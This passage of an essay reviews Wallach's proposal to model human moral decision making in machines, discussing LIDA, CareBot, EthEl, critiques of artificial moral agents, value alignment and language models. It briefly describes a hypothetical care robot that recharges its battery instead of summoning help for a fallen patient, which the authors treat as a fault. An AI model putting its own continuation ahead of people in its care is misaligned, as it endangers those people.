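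LIDA also had no codelets for morally relevant information, though much of its moral decision making would depend on them. The 2011 paper presents codelets as an advantage because nobody has to specify in advance which considerations bear on a situation. That is true of any particular situation, but a robot will pay attention to a patient's fear only if somebody has designed a codelet that looks for fear, or if the robot can learn to look for it. In 2010 the group had not yet designed the kind of learning this requires, though it published a model of it two years later. So LIDA shows where moral sensitivity would fit in a mind but leaves others to supply most of its content.

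### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

*Consciousness and Ethics* (2011) uses LIDA to argue that functional consciousness, meaning the broadcast, plays a part in most if not all moral decisions. It leaves open whether some decisions also require subjective experience, and it accepts that a machine without any consciousness could handle many situations by applying rules.

Their conclusion depends heavily on the choice of model. Nearly every action in LIDA follows a broadcast, and whatever is broadcast counts as conscious in the model, so anyone who adopts LIDA has more or less accepted the conclusion. Wallach's evolutionary hypothesis depends less on the model. He suggests that consciousness was useful to animals in unclear situations, where no instinct or habit settled what to do. An animal that sees a predator in the distance might keep watching, realise that the predator has just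 eaten, and go back to feeding her young. Wallach thinks that this sustained attention involves a simple kind of valuing, from which moral decisions could have developed. The hypothesis is plausible, but the paper includes no direct test of it.

### Whether anyone built it

CareBot seems to be the closest thing to a moral LIDA agent. Tamas Madl and Stan Franklin describe it in a chapter of Trappl's *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (2015). CareBot is a simulated care robot in a simple two-dimensional world with patients, a kitchen, medicine and a power outlet. It can fetch things for patients and alert a caregiver if a patient's vital signs are missing. In one scene, it is bringing food to one patient when another calls out. One coalition forms around the delivery and another around the call. The delivery would normally win, but a medical emergency would give the call much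 more activation, and CareBot would go to the second patient instead.

Madl and Franklin had implemented only these single-cycle decisions. If the food is a sugary dessert and the patient who asked for it is diabetic, they propose a detector for sugary food that activates a feeling of concern, which leads the robot to call a human. This is sensible, but it is close to the simple, special-purpose rules that Danielson recommended, and someone could think of it without a model of the human mind. If no human is available, the robot has to weigh the patient's autonomy against his health. That would take explicit rules and deliberation over many cycles, and CareBot had neither. (IDA could deliberate, but LIDA couldn't yet.) So the process in the software example, the most distinctive part of the 2010 proposal, was still only a design five years later.

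Madl and Franklin also propose a way to test such robots. For each function, the developers would first write a set of simulated situations with acceptable and unacceptable outcomes, perhaps drawn from legal cases, and would rerun them all after every change to the program. Madl and Franklin report no results from these tests in the chapter, and they consider LIDA still far from an adequate basis for human-like ethics.

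There is little sign that anyone developed the proposal further. By 2016, there were some seventy-five published papers on LIDA, according to *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* by Franklin, Madl and colleagues. The group's publication list, CCRG's *Papers*, runs to 2023 but has no title about moral decisions after the CareBot chapter. Later papers cover topics such as spatial memory, motivation and the self.

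This is a pity, because part of the proposal looks testable. Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014), in *LIDA*, say they intend the architecture for agents that replicate human experiments, and the group had already used it to model the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. Darley and Batson's experiment with hurried seminarians would have been a natural next step. In LIDA, an approaching deadline shortens the timer, so fewer objections come to mind before the agent acts. A simulation could have shown whether this is enough to make an agent walk past a man in a doorway, and whether it does so because it never registers his need or because it gives priority to the errand. Darley and Batson couldn't fully separate these two explanations.

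### McDermott and temptation

The computer scientist Drew McDermott had a more basic objection. In *What Matters to a Machine?* he took temptation as the model of an ethical dilemma, in which I know what I ought to do but my own interest, or that of someone I care about, pulls me the other way. He traced such conflicts to the peculiar architecture of the human brain, which he thought virtually impossible to automate, and concluded that we are very unlikely to build machines complex enough to act morally or immorally. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in their *Introduction* to a set of machine ethics papers, reply that few ethicists would accept his definition, because in a typical dilemma several actions are possible and we aren't sure which is right.

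Wallach and colleagues are right about the definition, and the case of the patient who refuses his pill because it makes him dizzy is a dilemma in their sense. But the employee who wants Photoshop at home faces the kind of dilemma McDermott describes, so it is a little surprising that they mention his objection without answering it. LIDA offers the beginnings of an answer, since a desire can drive the proposer while a rule drives the objector, and either can win. But nothing matters to the machine in the way that free software matters to the employee.

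CareBot comes closest to temptation with its battery, since one of its goals is to keep itself running. Madl and Franklin imagine a version that goes to recharge when it should be calling for help for someone who has fallen. They treat this as a fault for the developers to fix, and nobody would want a care robot that struggled with that temptation. So McDermott's objection is not much of a problem for people who build care robots. It is more serious for a comprehensive model of *human* moral decision making, which has to explain why people who know that copying the software is stealing sometimes copy it anyway.

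## What later machine ethics and language models show

Most builders of moral machines did not start from a model of the human mind. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) classified 49 papers describing 48 machines. Most of the designs were top-down, and a little under a quarter were hybrids. About a tenth of the papers used only learning techniques.

The survey has no separate category for cognitive models, and it describes only a handful. These include the 2010 LIDA proposal, CareBot, and a model that imitates neural mechanisms and combines preferences, past experience and emotional states with ethical rules. A fourth, Silicon Coppélia, adds weighted moral duties to a model of emotional decision making for use in health care. Tolmeijer and colleagues left out models of human moral decision making that could not be implemented from their descriptions,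 so there was more research of this kind than their list suggests.

One of the rule-based systems, EthEl, deals with the patient who refuses his medicine. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson designed it to monitor whether patients take their medication. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, an overseer tells the system when the medicine is due, the maximum harm a missed dose could do, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan use EthEl to argue that safety alone is not enough. A robot designed only to be safe might try to make the patient take every dose, whereas EthEl can weigh the harm against his right to refuse.

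EthEl is the kind of special-purpose machine that Danielson recommended, and it works without a comprehensive model of moral judgment. But a person has to supply the estimate of harm, and none of those three inputs would include the fact that the man thinks he has already had his pill. About three out of four systems in the survey also needed someone to prepare the input by hand, so they began after a person had picked out the relevant facts. Wallach thought a machine would need more than rules to pick out those facts. More than half of the papers reported no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The number of machines built without a model of human judgment is therefore weak evidence that such a model is unnecessary.

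### Can building machines teach us about morality?

Wallach's 2010 claim is mainly about what we learn from trying to build these machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) attack that idea directly in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They examine six reasons machine ethicists give for building AMAs and reject them all. The last, which they attribute to James Gips, James Moor and Vincent Wiegel, is that the work will improve our understanding of human morality. Gips had hoped that implementing ethical theories on a computer would expose the knowledge and assumptions built into those theories.

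Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason morally. Emotion, our evolutionary past and irrelevant features of a situation all influence us. A machine that perfectly emulated human morality would have to combine all these factors, so we learn little about people by implementing a theory.

This is a good objection to anyone who hopes to learn psychology by programming Kant's ethics into a machine. It is less effective against Gips, who was talking partly about the theories themselves, and it hardly applies to Wallach, who also thinks that theory is only part of moral judgment and relies on much of the same psychology. Their remark about combining all the factors is very close to his thesis.

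Their other arguments are about whether anyone should sell such machines. They point out that we make lawnmowers safe with guards, not with moral reasoning, and that a machine can do useful work in a life-and-death setting while a person makes the decisions. Their example is Corti, which listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and passes what it finds to the operator. They recommend a moratorium on commercial robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, partly to give academics time to study the issues. Wallach could accept all of this and still build prototypes to learn from them.

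In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) answered the critique separately and often disagreed with one another. Two of the answers bear on Wallach's claim. The Andersons say that a program that extracts principles from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases can find principles nobody has stated and can expose inconsistencies. Formosa and Ryan say that the Andersons' medical program, MedEthEx, discovered a new principle of medical ethics in this way.

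If the principle is new, it is a gain for medical ethics. But it describes what the experts' verdicts have in common and doesn't explain how any expert reaches one, which is what Wallach wanted to know. Two nurses could act on the same principle even if one reasons her way to a decision and the other reacts to the look on a patient's face.

The roboticist Alan Winfield comes closer to what Wallach had in mind. He doubts that using AMAs in the real world would be wise, but he wants to find out what cognitive machinery an ethical machine requires. In his experiments, a robot tries to stop other robots, which stand in for people, from falling into a hole. It uses an internal simulation to predict the results of its possible actions. Sometimes it cannot save them all, and Winfield concludes that it is a fallacy to expect robots to resolve such dilemmas better than people do. He also treats the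 work as a test of the theory that thinking involves internal simulation, but admits that the experiments are very simple and far from explaining human morality.

The robot shows that predicting other agents' movements helps prevent harm, and that a fairly simple mechanism can do it. It doesn't show that people use the same mechanism, but Wallach's 2010 article is worded modestly enough not to require that.

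Formosa and Ryan consider the objection that we could have learned the same things without building anything. They reply that this may be true, but it doesn't follow that we would have. This is fair, though it makes the benefit depend on what researchers would have done instead. They cite *Moral Machines*, not Wallach's article, for the idea that building artificial moral agents improves our understanding of morality. They cite the article only on whether machines could be conscious.

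### Moral judgment as an algorithm

In 2022, Awad, Levine and colleagues proposed a research programme in *Computational ethics* that resembles the one Wallach called for. Its goals are to help engineers build ethical AI systems and to describe human moral judgment in computational terms. They based it on David Marr's work on vision, which tried to describe seeing as a process that turns one kind of information into another, precisely enough for someone to program it.

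Wallach complained that each theory of moral judgment covers only part of it. Awad and colleagues object instead that many of the theories are too vague. A typical theory predicts only that people will make some choice more often in one situation than in another, which is too imprecise to program. A theory could cover every mechanism on Wallach's list and still be too vague.

They illustrate the programme with kidney exchange, where an algorithm matches donors to compatible patients. The obvious rule is to make as many matches as possible, but several sets of matches may reach the same maximum while giving kidneys to different people. The designers could choose among them by consulting ethicists' principles and the public's intuitions. If they decide to favour patients in better general health, they may find in testing that the algorithm disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more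 illnesses. They would then revise and retest the rule until the formal principles agree with people's considered judgments, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

This adds a procedure for deciding which judgments are satisfactory, which Wallach's proposal lacked. It is only a partial answer, because a group's principles and judgments can agree with each other and still share the same prejudice.

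In their second example, machines instead help people understand their own decisions. In an epidemic, doctors may have to decide which patients get scarce beds and ventilators, and official guidelines leave them some discretion. A learning algorithm could search their past decisions for factors that influence them without their knowing it. Some of these factors might be sound and others mere bias, and ethicists and clinicians, with advice from the public, would have to decide which are which. This is a more direct way to learn about human judgment than building a robot, because the data come from human decisions. But it would more readily show which factors matter to doctors than how those factors work together in their minds.

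Tolmeijer and colleagues help show a weakness in the comparison with vision. Researchers can check a vision system's answers because there is a fact about whether a picture shows a giraffe. People disagree about whether objective moral facts exist, and even those who believe in them admit that they are harder to identify than giraffes. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that this matters less in everyday situations, where experts and the public mostly agree. The programme should therefore do better on ordinary cases than on those where people most want help.

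### Value alignment

Meanwhile, AI researchers had taken up the similar problem of making an AI system's goals agree with human values, which they called "value alignment". One of them was Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. Wallach described their first conversation about it in his Carnegie Council talk, apparently from 2018. In the version he heard, machines would learn human values by observing how people behave. Wallach went up to Russell afterwards and said, "That sounds like a bottom-up approach to machine morality". By Wallach's account, Russell had no idea what he meant. The two then set up a project with three workshops for people from fields such as engineering ethics and AI. Most of the leaders of these fields had never met.

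Wallach was right about the resemblance, but the approach has a familiar problem because people often behave badly. A machine that got its values from watching Darley and Batson's hurried seminarians might learn that it is fine to walk past a groaning man when late. It would need a way to distinguish what people value from what they do, which it couldn't get just by watching more people.

In a later chapter, Wallach and the philosopher Shannon Vallor raised a different objection. They argued that utility functions and preferences leave out intrinsically ethical concepts. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. For the patient who refuses his pill because it makes him dizzy, a machine might compare how strongly he wants to skip it with how strongly his daughter wants him to take it. But his right to refuse differs from even a strong preference, because it limits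 what his daughter may do however much she wants him to take the pill.

A programmer might get the correct result in this case by attaching a huge penalty to overriding a refusal. But the programmer would have to understand the right to refuse in order to know when the penalty applies, for instance whether it still applies when the man is delirious. The objection also counts against LIDA, which weighs duties and wishes on a single scale.

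### Language models

Language models are a harder test of Wallach's claim because their developers didn't start by designing a model of moral cognition. The models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, including many arguments, novels and requests for advice. Developers then train them further on judgments about their answers, and some also use written principles. In Wallach and Allen's terms, this is roughly a hybrid approach, although the principles may shape what a model learns without being used to check each thing it does.

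These models have overcome some of the obstacles that held back earlier machines. Guarini had to code the facts of each case for his network, while a language model can use a nurse's notes as written. If she writes that the patient looked puzzled when he refused his pill, the model can suggest that he may think he has already taken it. If she writes that he is clear-headed and the pill makes him dizzy, the model can explain why she should accept his refusal and talk to his doctor.

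This is strong evidence against the view that engineers must understand human moral decision making much better before they can build such a system. Wallach came close to that view in 2009, but the 2010 article does not include that requirement.

Language models weaken Wallach's argument that builders learn what moral judgment involves because they have to implement every part of it. Language model developers don't have to list the parts. They can train a model to recognise a patient's false belief without deciding how it should represent beliefs, so they may finish knowing little more about theory of mind than when they started.

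Researchers can still learn from the finished model. Awad and colleagues report that the neural networks behind most recent progress in computer vision learn layers of representation analogous to those in human vision. A language model may likewise have learned some of the structure of human moral judgment from text. If researchers found such structure, it could suggest hypotheses about people. They would still have to test those hypotheses on people, because a model can reach the same verdict as a person in a different way.

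Giving good moral answers is also different from reliably acting well. Someone who asks a model what to do about a patient's refusal has already noticed the problem and picked out the facts. Suppose instead the model is processing four hundred requests for repeat prescriptions, and one patient has stopped asking for his heart medicine. Nobody has told the model this is a moral question. It might give excellent advice about the patient if asked, but close his file because there is no request to process. Darley and Batson's seminarians showed a similar gap between what they were thinking about and what they did. To find out how a model behaves, testers would have to include tasks in which it must notice the moral problem itself, and repeat them when it has other work to finish.

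Even a machine with good rules can be fragile. Winfield reports in Poulsen and colleagues that he and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of code. A language model doesn't have this weakness, because its moral dispositions aren't set by a single line, but for the same reason an inspector can't read the code to confirm that the model will respect a patient's refusal.

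Feigned emotion is a separate problem. In the Carnegie Council talk, Wallach objected to robots that pretend to be empathetic when they clearly can't feel what another person is feeling, and called this "a very dangerous road". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins similarly worried that calling a robot "moral" invites people to believe it cares about them. The same concern applies to a language model that writes a comforting reply, even if its advice is good.

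Formosa and Ryan answer that pretended emotion, like an actor's, need not be deceptive in a morally troubling way as long as people know at some level that it is pretence. This seems right for most adults using a chatbot. Formosa and Ryan are especially concerned about young children, who can't tell pretence from reality, and suggest that parents supervise children's use of such machines or that we limit it. A confused elderly patient who talks to a machine every evening may need similar protection.
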